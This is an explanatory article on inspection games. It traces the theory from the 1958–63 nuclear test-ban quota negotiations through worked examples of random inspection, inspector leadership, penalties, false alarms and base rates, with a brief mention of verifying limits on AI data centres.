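# Inspection games and the allocation of limited verification effort

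## What is an inspection game, and what problem was it built to solve?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one player, the inspector, checks whether another, the inspectee, is keeping an agreement. The inspector has too few inspections to check everything, and the inspectee may gain by breaking the agreement if nobody notices. The model belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security among the model's uses, but the subject began with nuclear weapons.

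### Three inspections or twenty

In October 1958 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, then the only nuclear powers, opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to end all nuclear tests. Underground tests were hard to identify because seismographs record both explosions and earthquakes, and seismologists could not always tell them apart. The negotiators considered on-site inspections for the doubtful cases, in which a foreign team would survey the site from the air and on the ground, and drill if necessary.

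Doubtful cases would be common. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* gives an estimate of perhaps 100 demands for inspection a year, even excluding everything below five kilotons. The Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies and would accept nothing near that number, so the talks turned into bargaining over an annual quota. Soviet consent limited the number of inspections more than money or staff did. The figures below come from the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, Time's *world test ban chronology* and President Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), which he wrote in December 1962.

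| Date | American figure (inspections a year) | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| April 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

By the spring of 1963, the two sides were four or five inspections a year apart. According to the National Academies, some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. The two governments also disagreed about automatic seismic stations and how an inspection team would work. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The treaty that the three governments concluded that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

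The two sides also disputed where the numbers came from. The early American figure of about 20 was based on how many tremors a year would meet the agreed seismic criteria for a suspicious event. The Soviet side wanted a political decision instead. When Washington halved its demand, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko replied that this proved the old figure had never had a foundation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Romania's delegate made the same point two months later in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963), quoting American politicians and officials who had admitted that their government's calculations rested on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, judges that neither the three nor the seven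 came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. That seems right about the last round of bargaining, but less fair to the original 20, which did have a technical argument behind it, though perhaps a bad one.

A quota of any size also raises a question outside seismology, which is how the inspector should use her visits. Suppose a year brings 100 doubtful tremors and she may visit seven. She has to let 93 go, and a state that wants to test can choose its moment. If she always goes to the largest tremors, the state can run a small test. If she has used all seven visits by June, it can test in July. If she saves them for an alarming case, the year may end with visits unused. (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report of April 1963, described a Western offer of a total of about 30 inspections over seven years, which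 would have eased this last problem because unused visits would not have lapsed each December.) The value of a quota therefore depends on both how the inspector uses it and how the other side expects her to use it, and seven unpredictable visits could well deter a violator more than twenty predictable ones.

The American delegate Stelle told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that with inspection quotas in single digits, each inspection had to deter as much as possible. He therefore asked that the inspecting side, not the host, choose which events to visit. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had already put the problem in mathematical form. It set up a game in which an inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events from a longer series. Its examples were goods from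 an assembly line, under a limit on military production, and seismic events under a test ban.

### A ticket inspector and a passenger

Every inspection game consists of players, the actions available to each, and their payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes the outcome of both players' actions. The most important payoffs for the inspectee are the gain from an undetected violation and the penalty for a detected one, both measured relative to compliance.

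For example, a train has two carriages, and the inspector has time to check only one before the next stop. A passenger without a ticket must sit in one of them. If the inspector checks that carriage, the passenger pays the railway a fine of 60 euros; otherwise he pays nothing. The railway gains exactly what the passenger loses, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Suppose the inspector always checks the front carriage. Regular fare dodgers notice and sit at the back. She switches to the back, and after a week or so they have all moved to the front. Any fixed habit fails once the other side has learned it. A mixed strategy, which is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, avoids this problem. Here the inspector can toss a coin. The fare dodger then pays 30 euros on average wherever he sits, and if he also picks his seat by a coin toss, the inspector collects 30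 euros on average from either carriage. Neither of them can do better by changing only their own plan. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium.

The passenger can also buy a ticket for 4 euros. That is far less than the average fine of 30 euros, so he buys one, and the inspector has deterred him without catching anybody. If the train has twenty carriages and still only one inspector, the average fine falls to 3 euros. This is less than the ticket price, so a passenger who cares only about money rides without a ticket. The inspector is as observant as before and the fine for being caught is the same, but coverage, here the probability that the inspector checks a given carriage, has dropped from one half to one twentieth.

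In the same example, the railway with two carriages collects an average of 30 euros from a fare dodger but only 4 from an honest passenger. Almost all treaty inspectors, by contrast, would much rather a state comply than catch it working toward a bomb. A zero-sum game misrepresents this preference, so von Stengel follows his zero-sum analysis with a version in which a detected violation leaves both players worse off than compliance would have. Michael Maschler had introduced games of this kind in the 1960s, along with the idea of an inspector who announces her random plan beforehand.

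So far we have assumed that the inspector's checks are always accurate. Real checks can go wrong in two ways. She may accept a forged ticket, which is called a miss. The probability of a miss is usually written β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Her ticket reader may also reject a valid ticket, which is called a false alarm and has probability α. If she detects nine in ten of the forgeries she checks, β is 0.1, and a passenger with a forged ticket on the two-carriage train has a one half times 0.9, or 45 percent, chance of being caught. A stricter setting on the reader would catch more forgeries, but it would also reject more valid tickets that are creased.

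Statisticians treat this as a problem of hypothesis testing. The inspector starts from the assumption that the inspectee has complied, and decides whether her data are unusual enough to reject it. The problem is also a game because the inspectee helps produce the data and, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) point out in *Inspection games*, can manipulate them to conceal an illegal action. In the test-ban talks, mistaking an explosion for an earthquake meant missing a violation, while mistaking an earthquake for an explosion was a false alarm that, under a quota, could use up one of the year's few visits.

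### Why it is neither quality control nor a manhunt

Inspection games involve an adversary who acts strategically. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this to distinguish them from quality control and the prevention of random accidents. A factory that tests fifty light bulbs from a batch of ten thousand also has limited effort and can make both kinds of error, but nobody is trying to hide the defective bulbs. Dresher had started from the same distinction. An arms-control inspector has to allow for tampering, because the other side may alter the collection she samples from to make detection less likely. The mathematics sometimes overlaps, and Avenhaus and Krieger count some models used in quality control as related to theirs.

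A search for a fugitive does have an opponent who thinks. The example in Avenhaus and Krieger is a submarine that tries to escape a destroyer in wartime. The submarine breaks no rule by hiding, and the destroyer's only task is to find it. An inspectee, by contrast, has accepted a rule and can keep to it at any time, and the inspector mainly wants the inspectee to do so. A destroyer that never finds a submarine has failed, but an inspectorate that never finds a violation may have succeeded completely or may have missed every one, and its list of clean inspections will look the same in both cases. The inspector can therefore seldom tell from her results whether her plan is working, which is one reason the theory puts so much weight on what a rational inspectee would do.

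The best-known official statement of this aim comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the IAEA's standard text for negotiating agreements under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It says the agency's checks, called "safeguards", should detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and deter such diversion "by the risk of early detection". A significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough to make one explosive device.

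That text already contains most of the elements of an inspection game. The inspector hopes to influence a possible violator, and detection comes too late if the bomb is already finished. Effort is also limited. The IAEA must avoid hampering a state's nuclear industry, must ask for no more information than it needs, and should use random sampling, among other means, to keep costs down. The stated objective doesn't specify how large the risk has to be or how early "early" is. Avenhaus and Krieger show that a modeller can treat timeliness in two ways, either by trying to shorten the time between the start of a violation and its detection, or by setting a deadline and considering only whether detection comes before it.

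*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's first decades into phases. From about 1961 to 1968, the period of Dresher's RAND memorandum, researchers worked on the test ban and cared more about strategy than about measurement error. With the non-proliferation treaty and the IAEA's safeguards, they turned to accounting for nuclear material, where measurement errors are unavoidable, so their models had to include statistical decision theory. After 1985, interest grew in how the politics and techniques of verification interact, alongside treaties on missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and what many saw as failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. The 2002 survey, a chapter in a handbook of game theory, covered accounting and environmental control as well as disarmament. By 2020 there were so many models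 of inspection timing alone that Avenhaus and Krieger wrote a monograph of more than 400 pages to sort out which assumptions belonged to which model, and added nine new models where they saw gaps.

Daley recommends that anyone who wants verifiable limits on advanced AI study the old dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven. A single data center (a building full of computer chips) may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs. The question is which results of the theory still hold when an inspector must divide a few visits among many such data centers, nearly all of which are doing legitimate work and any of which could do prohibited work.

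## Why must inspections be random, and what does announcing the plan change?

The Geneva delegates argued over how many visits to allow, and the fare-dodging example showed why visits should be hard to predict. That leaves the question of how often an inspector should visit a given site when each visit uses limited resources and the inspectee is trying to guess her plan. For a single site, a heavier penalty need not reduce violations, and the inspector can do far better by publishing her plan than by keeping it secret.

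### The game at one site

In a given month, the inspectee complies or violates, and the inspector visits or stays away. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. We ignore false alarms for now.

The inspectee gets 0 for complying, gains g from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. The inspector gets 0 if the inspectee complies and she does not visit. She loses c whenever she visits, which may represent money and staff or, as in Geneva, friction with the host. She loses L from an undetected violation and a from a detected one, where a is less than L but greater than 0 because she would have preferred compliance. A visit to a violating site detects the violation with probability 1 − β.

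Let g = 1, b = 4, β = 0.2, c = 1, L = 10 and a = 2. If the inspector visits a violator, the violator's expected payoff is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3, and the inspector's is −1 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −4.6.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | inspector −1, inspectee 0 | inspector −4.6, inspectee −3 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector −10, inspectee +1 |

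No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable, because in every cell one player would do better by switching. If she is sure to visit, he complies. Her visits are then wasted, so she stops, and he violates. She then starts visiting again, because −4.6 is better for her than −10, and he returns to compliance.

This circle depends on two conditions. First, a visit that is sure to happen must make violation unprofitable, which means (1 − β)b > βg. Second, a visit to a violator must be worth its cost, which means c < (1 − β)(L − a). Both hold comfortably here, since 3.2 > 0.2 and 1 < 6.4. If the second failed, an inspector who was free to choose would never visit, so the inspectee would always violate.

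The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, and each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent. (A player who strictly preferred one action would always take it, and the circle would start again.) Suppose the inspector visits with probability p. She then catches a violator with probability p(1 − β), and his expected payoff from violating is g − p(1 − β)(g + b). Compliance gives him 0, so he is indifferent when

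p = g / ((g + b)(1 − β)) = 1 / (5 × 0.8) = 0.25.

Now suppose he violates with probability q. A visit costs her c, and it saves her L − a whenever it reveals a violation, which happens with probability q(1 − β). She is indifferent when

q = c / ((1 − β)(L − a)) = 1 / (0.8 × 8) ≈ 0.16.

At these rates the inspector's expected payoff is about −1.56, whether or not she visits in a given month. The inspectee's is 0, the same as if he always complied. His violations hurt her a good deal and on average gain him nothing, which suggests that another arrangement could make her better off without making him worse off.

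*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) gives two readings of such numbers that are more natural than a government tossing a weighted coin over whether to break a treaty. Its main example is drivers and traffic police. In the first reading, each side may know its own payoffs exactly and the other's only roughly. Each then has a definite best choice, and the frequencies approach the equilibrium as the uncertainty shrinks. In the second, drivers may copy whatever has worked better lately, and q is the share of speeders on the road. The first reading suits a single state better. The 0.16 is then the chance, as the inspector sees it, that the state's private reasons have led it to violate.

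### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

The penalty b appears in the formula for p but not in the one for q. If b rises from 4 to 9, the inspector visits half as often and catches one violation in ten instead of one in five. The inspectee violates exactly as often as before, because the violation rate must leave the inspector indifferent between visiting and not visiting, and her payoffs have not changed.

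| Change from the example | Inspection probability p | Violation probability q | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.16 | −1.56 |
| Penalty b rises from 4 to 9 | 0.125 | 0.16 | −1.56 |
| Cost of a visit c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| Miss probability β falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.20 | 0.125 | −1.25 |
| Loss from a detected violation a rises from 2 to 6 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −3.13 |

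Cheaper visits and better instruments do reduce violations. In the last row, the inspectorate dislikes discovering a violation almost as much as missing one, perhaps because a discovery would start a diplomatic crisis. It therefore has less reason to inspect, and in equilibrium it faces twice as many violations.

Tsebelis used the penalty result to criticize policy analysis more generally. He described what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as part of nature. Police, unlike the weather, respond to what people do, and they patrol less when drivers slow down. He argued that economists of crime had made this mistake when they concluded that higher fines reduce speeding. He accepted that drivers may slow down at first, but the police then notice and cut their patrols, and drivers speed up again. In the end, only the amount of policing has changed.

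In Tsebelis's model, rewarding compliance doesn't reduce violations either. In the example above, a payment of 0.5 for compliance reduces the net gain from violating to 0.5 and raises the net penalty to 4.5, so the inspection rate halves but the violation rate stays at 0.16. Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated firms, subordinates in an organisation and economic sanctions between states. He advised changing the monitors' incentives to reduce violations.

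Tsebelis had little empirical support. He cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with his argument, but it would also be expected if penalties deter crime and the effect is hard to measure, or if most offenders don't know what the penalty is.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1990), a three-way exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco objected that police and public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. This is a serious objection, because an inspector who expects future encounters may inspect now so that people believe her later, and the single-month game leaves out that motive. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in another paper called *Crime and Punishment*, judged that Tsebelis's main criticism had nevertheless survived the commentary.

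The algebra is sound, but it covers fewer cases than Tsebelis's examples suggest, partly because it tacitly assumes that the penalty doesn't change the inspector's own payoffs. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses a game in which the inspector collects the fine. The violation probability is c / (λ(l + f)), where λ is the detection probability, l is both the violator's profit and the inspector's loss, and f is the fine. A higher fine makes each visit more worthwhile to the inspector, so violations fall. A railway may well be in this position, but the IAEA collects nothing, and a penalty such as trade sanctions costs the states that impose it. If raising b from 4 to 9 also raised a from 2 to 4, the violation rate would rise from 0.16 to 0.21.

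A second assumption, that Tsebelis's police can always patrol more if they want to, matters more for arms control. Suppose instead that a quota limits the inspector to a visit in one month out of five, below the 0.25 that she needs. With b = 4, a violator's expected payoff is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = +0.2, so he violates every month. If b rises to 6, his expected payoff falls to −0.12. The quota now allows more visits than she needs, so the mixed equilibrium returns and the violation rate drops from 1 to 0.16. A heavier penalty may therefore greatly reduce violations when an inspectorate is already doing all it can.

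### What happened in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced an experimental design for testing the prediction that stiffer punishment reduces inspection but not crime. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe two experiments on this question with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors and half potential thieves for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer put them into new groups of two thieves and two inspectors. A thief could take money from the other thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one thief, and could pay 5 points to check on him and receive 10 if he had stolen.

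A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one. In equilibrium, thieves would steal half the time under either punishment, and inspectors would check 83 percent of cases under the light punishment but 20 percent under the heavy one.

Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, a talk on an experiment with the same payoffs and number of subjects, estimated that heavy punishment cut theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. In equilibrium, theft would not have changed and inspection would have fallen by 63 points. Inspectors adjusted far too little, checking too seldom when punishment was light and too often when it was heavy.

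Given those inspectors, the thieves' behaviour made sense. Theft pays under the light punishment when the inspection rate is below 83 percent, but under the heavy one only when it is below 20 percent. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are *not* fully rational, which reverses the usual explanation for why it sometimes fails. More simply, the heavier penalty worked because the inspectors were slow to cut back their inspections in response.

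These were mostly small decisions by students, and at the exchange rate in Rauhut's talk, an inspection cost ten cents. Fifteen rounds under each punishment may also be too few for inspectors to learn how much less they can inspect. Still, an inspectorate with an annual budget and a long planning cycle is probably slower to adjust than a student at a computer. If so, a heavier penalty could deter violations for years before inspections became less frequent.

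Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, ran an inspection game in which employers could pay to find out whether a worker had made a high or a low effort. They compared fines for low effort with bonuses for high effort. Standard theory predicts that fines deter shirking and that bonuses, perversely, encourage it. This does not contradict Tsebelis if the employer receives the fine and pays the bonus, because the fine then makes checking more attractive and the bonus makes it more expensive to check an honest worker. In the experiment, fines did deter shirking, but bonuses did not make people work harder. The joint earnings of employers and workers were 19 percent higher with fines than with bonuses, according to *Bankers, beware*, the researchers' summary for general readers. In both sets of experiments, penalties reduced violations among real people. The Leipzig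 result is harder for the theory to explain, since the inspectors' rewards there were the same under both punishments.

### Announcing the plan

Everything so far assumes that the two players choose at the same time. In Maschler's 1966 game, the inspector first announces and commits to a probability of inspection, and the inspectee then decides what to do. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel gives a compact version of the argument for a game with one site and one decision, which can be followed using the numbers above.

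If the inspector announces a probability below 0.25, violation has a positive expected payoff, so the inspectee violates for certain. Her payoff then ranges from −10, if she announces that she will never visit, to about −8.65 just below 0.25. If she announces 0.26, violation has a negative expected payoff, so he complies, and her only cost is that of her visits, which averages 0.26 a month. Higher probabilities only raise this cost, up to 1 if she visits every month. Her best plan is therefore to announce a probability just above 0.25, at a cost of about 0.25, compared with the 1.56 she loses when they choose simultaneously.

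At an inspection probability of exactly 0.25, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that he would make the choice that suits the inspector, and noted that she could otherwise announce a slightly higher probability. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir showed in 1991, according to von Stengel, that this assumption is unnecessary. If the inspectee violated at 0.25, the inspector would do better by announcing slightly more, so in equilibrium he must comply.

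The inspector visits in about one month in four whether or not she announces her plan. The inspected party's expected payoff is 0 in both cases, so he has no reason to object to the announcement. The only change is that he never violates, instead of violating 16 percent of the time. He could not announce a plan first himself because, as von Stengel points out, a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly declare in public that it will sometimes break the rules.

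When the inspector leads, a larger penalty also reduces the inspections needed. With b = 9 instead of 4, announcing a rate just above 0.125 is enough to get full compliance with half as many inspections. Tsebelis thought his result would hold even if the police moved first, because if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop speeding and the police would then want to patrol less. They would want to, but a leader in Maschler's sense is committed to the announced rate and cannot lower it. Tsebelis's police move first without making that commitment, so their announcement is worth very little.

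An inspector who commits to visiting every month also gets full compliance, and at a cost of 1 she is still better off than in the simultaneous game. Randomising is better still, because a credible one-in-four chance of a visit deters violations just as well at a quarter of the cost. When she has too few visits to cover every month, as in the test-ban talks, she has to randomise.

### Could an international inspectorate do this?

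*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) states that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. In the paper's model, the inspector announces a test procedure, a rule that specifies which measurements will raise an alarm, and the inspectee decides what to do once he knows it. An agency can publish such a rule, and anyone can later check whether the agency followed it. A promise to visit with a certain probability is harder to check, because almost any sequence of visits is compatible with it.

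The inspectee has to trust the odds without being able to foresee the result. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel with a verifiable probability, which decides on a visit just as the inspectee makes his choice. Pencil and paper can provide a close substitute. At the start of each month, the inspector gives a third party a sealed number from one to four. The inspectee then names a number openly, and she visits if the two match. He can't foresee a visit because her number is hidden, and she can't avoid a match because she chose first. Either of them can keep the odds at one in four by picking at random. When the third party opens the envelope at the end of the month, the inspectee can check that she followed the result. A randomising device is therefore the easiest requirement to meet, provided that visas and travel bookings don't reveal the visit in advance.

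Without such a device, the inspectee can judge the inspection rate only from the inspector's record, and that takes a long time. An inspector who keeps to a rate of 0.25 has about a 6 percent chance of making no visits in ten months. The inspectee would need around 300 months, or 25 years, to tell that rate from 0.20 with reasonable confidence, yet at 0.20 he should violate every time. He may also underrate her instruments or doubt that the penalty will follow. If he violates because he wrongly believes the rate is too low to deter him, she loses more than 8, while announcing a rate of 0.35 leaves her only 0.10 worse off than the minimum rate would. An inspectorate that is unsure what the other side believes should therefore announce a rate well above the calculated one.

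The hardest part is committing to the plan. Once the inspectee complies, each visit costs the inspector 1 and finds nothing, so she would prefer to skip it. The governments that pay her would too, and after ten years of clean reports they will question the travel expense. Agency staff draw their salaries whether or not they travel, so skipping a visit saves less than its full cost, which slightly reduces the temptation. To make the commitment firmer, von Stengel suggests writing an overall frequency of inspection into the treaty, together with a public randomisation device.

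Such a clause would be unlike the 1963 quotas of three or seven visits a year, which set a maximum on what the inspecting side could demand. Leadership requires a minimum. The host state will enforce a maximum, since it can refuse any further visits, but it has no reason to complain when a visit doesn't take place. If the inspectorate reported its draws and its visits to every party to the treaty, the host's rivals could see that a visit was missing and would have a reason to protest.

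## How much risk of detection is enough to deter a violation?

In the one-site example, the inspector kept the inspectee honest by announcing that it would visit in just over one month out of four. That rate depended on an instrument that detects four violations in five, a penalty four times the size of the gain, and a test that gives no false alarms. If the instrument is weak enough or the penalty light enough, the required probability of a visit rises above 1, and even a visit every month can't deter a violation.

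### The deterrence condition

As in the one-site game, a visit that is certain to take place deters if (1 − β)b, the violator's expected loss from being caught, is at least βg, his expected gain from escaping. Adding (1 − β)g to both sides and dividing by g + b gives the deterrence condition:

1 − β ≥ g / (g + b).

Only the ratio of the penalty to the gain matters.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Detection probability needed |
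|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

In the one-site example, the ratio was 4, so a 20 percent risk of detection was enough to deter a violation. The instrument detected 80 percent of violations, so the inspector needed to visit in only one month out of four, which gave a violator a detection risk of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

If the chance of detecting a violation during a visit is below the threshold, visiting every site once does not deter violations. With an instrument that detects only 15 percent of violations, a violator expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = +0.25 even if the inspector is certain to come, so he violates. If the state has fifty sites and he needs only one, he still has an 85 percent chance of escaping detection there, and her visits to the other forty-nine don't change that. The same is true of 500 sites and 500 visits.

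A second visit to the same site can help. If the two visits miss independently, they detect a violation with probability 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, which is enough to deter it. But they may well not be independent. If the first team missed the violation because it was in a room that inspectors may not enter, the second team will miss it too. The inspector is also better off if the violation needs several sites at once, since each visit then gives her another chance to detect it. Otherwise, an inspectorate with a weak instrument should improve the instrument before it adds sites.

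Inspections can also deter by making a violation less attractive, even if they never find one. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, made this point about short-notice inspections under the strategic arms treaty that Washington and Moscow were then negotiating. They reported a belief that the Soviet Union would do whatever it could to keep such an inspection from detecting a violation. But hiding a violation costs money and slows the work. If a violator has to spend h on concealment whether or not it succeeds, his gain falls to g − h and his penalty rises to b + h, so the detection probability needed to deter him falls to (g − h) / (g + b). With g = 1 and b = 4, spending half the gain on concealment cuts the required probability from 20 to 10 percent.

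The gain from a violation also depends on what the inspectee could get honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study lenders and other institutions that check some of the claims applicants make. In a simplified version of their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if the lender catches him. Faking saves him 0.4, so a 20 percent risk of detection deters it. If the credential cost only 0.4, a 10 percent risk would be enough. Similarly, a state that can buy reactor fuel cheaply and reliably has less to gain from a secret enrichment plant, at least if it wants the plant for fuel.

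### False alarms and the alarm threshold

Suppose now that the test sometimes accuses a compliant party, and that each false alarm costs him e before the matter is cleared up. When the inspector visits with probability p, compliance gives him −pαe instead of 0, while violation still gives him g − p(1 − β)(g + b). He complies if the first is at least as large as the second, which means

p ≥ g / ((1 − β)(g + b) − αe).

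The false alarm term reduces the denominator and so raises the required inspection probability. An inspectee who risks punishment even when he complies has less reason to comply.

With most tests, the inspector can miss fewer violations by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. In this example, an instrument's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 at a compliant site or 2 at a violating one. The inspector raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold. The table uses g = 1, b = 4 and e = 3. The last column shows her average monthly cost when the inspectee complies, with a cost of 1 per visit and 3 per false alarm.

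| Alarm threshold | False alarm probability α | Detection probability 1 − β | Required inspection probability | Inspector's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 16% | above 1 | cannot deter |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 98% | 0.30 | 0.74 |

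At a threshold of 3, the test rarely leads to an accusation, so it can't deter violations even if the inspector visits every month. Lowering the threshold strengthens deterrence at first, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0 weakens deterrence, because the chance of catching a violator rises by only 4 percentage points while the chance of accusing an honest party rises by 19. That makes violating slightly worse for the inspectee and complying much worse. False alarms also hurt the inspector, so the best deterrent plan for her uses a stricter standard of evidence than the plan with the fewest visits. In this example, her best threshold is about 1.4, with a false alarm rate of about 8 percent.

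Lippitz and Strait derived the same compliance condition by ranking the four possible outcomes for the inspectee and comparing the average value of complying with that of evading. They concluded that an inspecting side is unlikely to enforce compliance if it responds to minimal evidence or if it waits too long. Only a better verification system can reduce both false alarms and missed violations. They also ranked a groundless accusation as the worst outcome for the inspectee, worse than a justified one, though they noted that their main results did not depend on this ranking. If the ranking is right, e is larger than b, and a test that always raised an alarm would make violation the better choice. Avenhaus and Krieger instead assume that a false alarm harms the inspectee less than a detected violation does.

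Medical and biological researchers usually set α by convention, often at 5 percent. Avenhaus and Krieger reject this for international safeguards because a false alarm there can have serious consequences for both sides. Avenhaus and Okada derive α from the deterrence condition. For each possible α, the inspector finds the test with the lowest miss probability against the violation that is hardest for that test to detect. She then announces the test whose α leaves the inspectee just indifferent between complying and violating. Since he complies, her only losses come from false alarms, and she has no reason to accept more of them than deterrence requires. With the instrument in the table and a visit that is certain to happen, the rule gives a false alarm rate of about 0.2 percent and a detection probability of only 20 percent, which is enough to deter a violation because the penalty is so heavy.

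False alarms can also give away the inspector's plan. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyses a game, motivated by environmental inspections, in which the inspector makes one secret visit during a fixed period and a thorough check follows at the end. The operator learns from a false alarm that the visit is over, so he violates immediately. The harm in this game is small. The paper's formula implies that if the visit never misses a violation, a false alarm rate of 10 percent raises the expected time before detection from 36.8 to 37.6 percent of the period. But the game does not count any direct harm from the accusation itself, which probably does most of the damage in arms control.

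The penalty and the detection probability can substitute for each other, since a violator responds only to their combined effect. But a heavier penalty also does more harm to honest parties who are wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little auditing, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more auditing. In their model, total welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to deter violations.

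### One violator in a thousand inspections

Suppose an inspectorate inspects 1,000 sites, one of which is in violation. Its test has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm at a compliant site and an 80 percent chance of detecting a violation. The inspectorate should expect about ten false alarms and 0.8 genuine ones, so any given alarm has only about a 7 percent chance of being genuine. Doctors who screen healthy people for rare diseases face the same base-rate problem.

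Unlike a patient, who doesn't choose to be ill, an operator chooses whether to violate, as Rothenstein and Zamir point out. The share of violators therefore depends partly on how the inspectorate treats alarms. Suppose its officials work out the 7 percent, conclude that each alarm is probably a mistake, and take no action. They may be right every time, but a state that learns of the habit can violate safely. The problem gets worse as deterrence succeeds, because with fewer violators a larger share of the alarms is false. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, inspectees comply in the vast majority of cases.

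The inspector can deal with this by committing in advance to follow up every alarm, however innocent she thinks the state is. The follow-up can be a second inspection, which is much less drastic than an accusation. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.1 on average, and an alarm confirmed by both tests has about an 86 percent chance of being genuine. The detection probability falls from 80 to 64 percent, still far above the 20 percent needed. A quiet second visit should also harm a compliant party much less than a public charge, which lowers e. But some false alarms have a lasting cause, such as an unusual but legal process at the plant, and repeating the same measurement will give the same wrong result, so the follow-up should use a different method where possible.

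### Payoffs that nobody can measure

The condition depends only on the ratio of b to g. A railway knows its ticket price and its fine, but the ratio is very uncertain for a state because nobody knows what a nuclear weapon is worth to a particular government or how much that government fears sanctions. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 9, the required detection probability could be anywhere from 50 down to 10 percent. Factions within one government may also disagree about the ratio.

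Avenhaus and Krieger accept that in many applications such payoffs "can be estimated only very roughly or not at all". They therefore separate choosing an inspection plan from judging whether it will deter a violation. In a zero-sum game that assumes a violation will occur, the best plan depends only on technical parameters, such as the number of visits and the probability that a visit misses the violation. The inspectee's gains and losses, which are political parameters, matter only for judging deterrence.

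In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, an inspector makes a full check at the end of the year and one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If she chooses among these three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the expected time to detection is at most five and a half months, whenever the violation begins. The example leaves out misses and false alarms. She can calculate this plan without knowing the other side's motives. It deters if the penalty outweighs the gain from five and a half months of undetected violation. If the penalty is smaller, the plan fails to deter but still limits the expected delay as well as a single extra visit can. Avenhaus and Krieger call the plan robust because she can use it in both cases. If the penalty outweighs the gain from six months of undetected violation, a mid-year visit also deters, even if everybody knows the date in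 advance.

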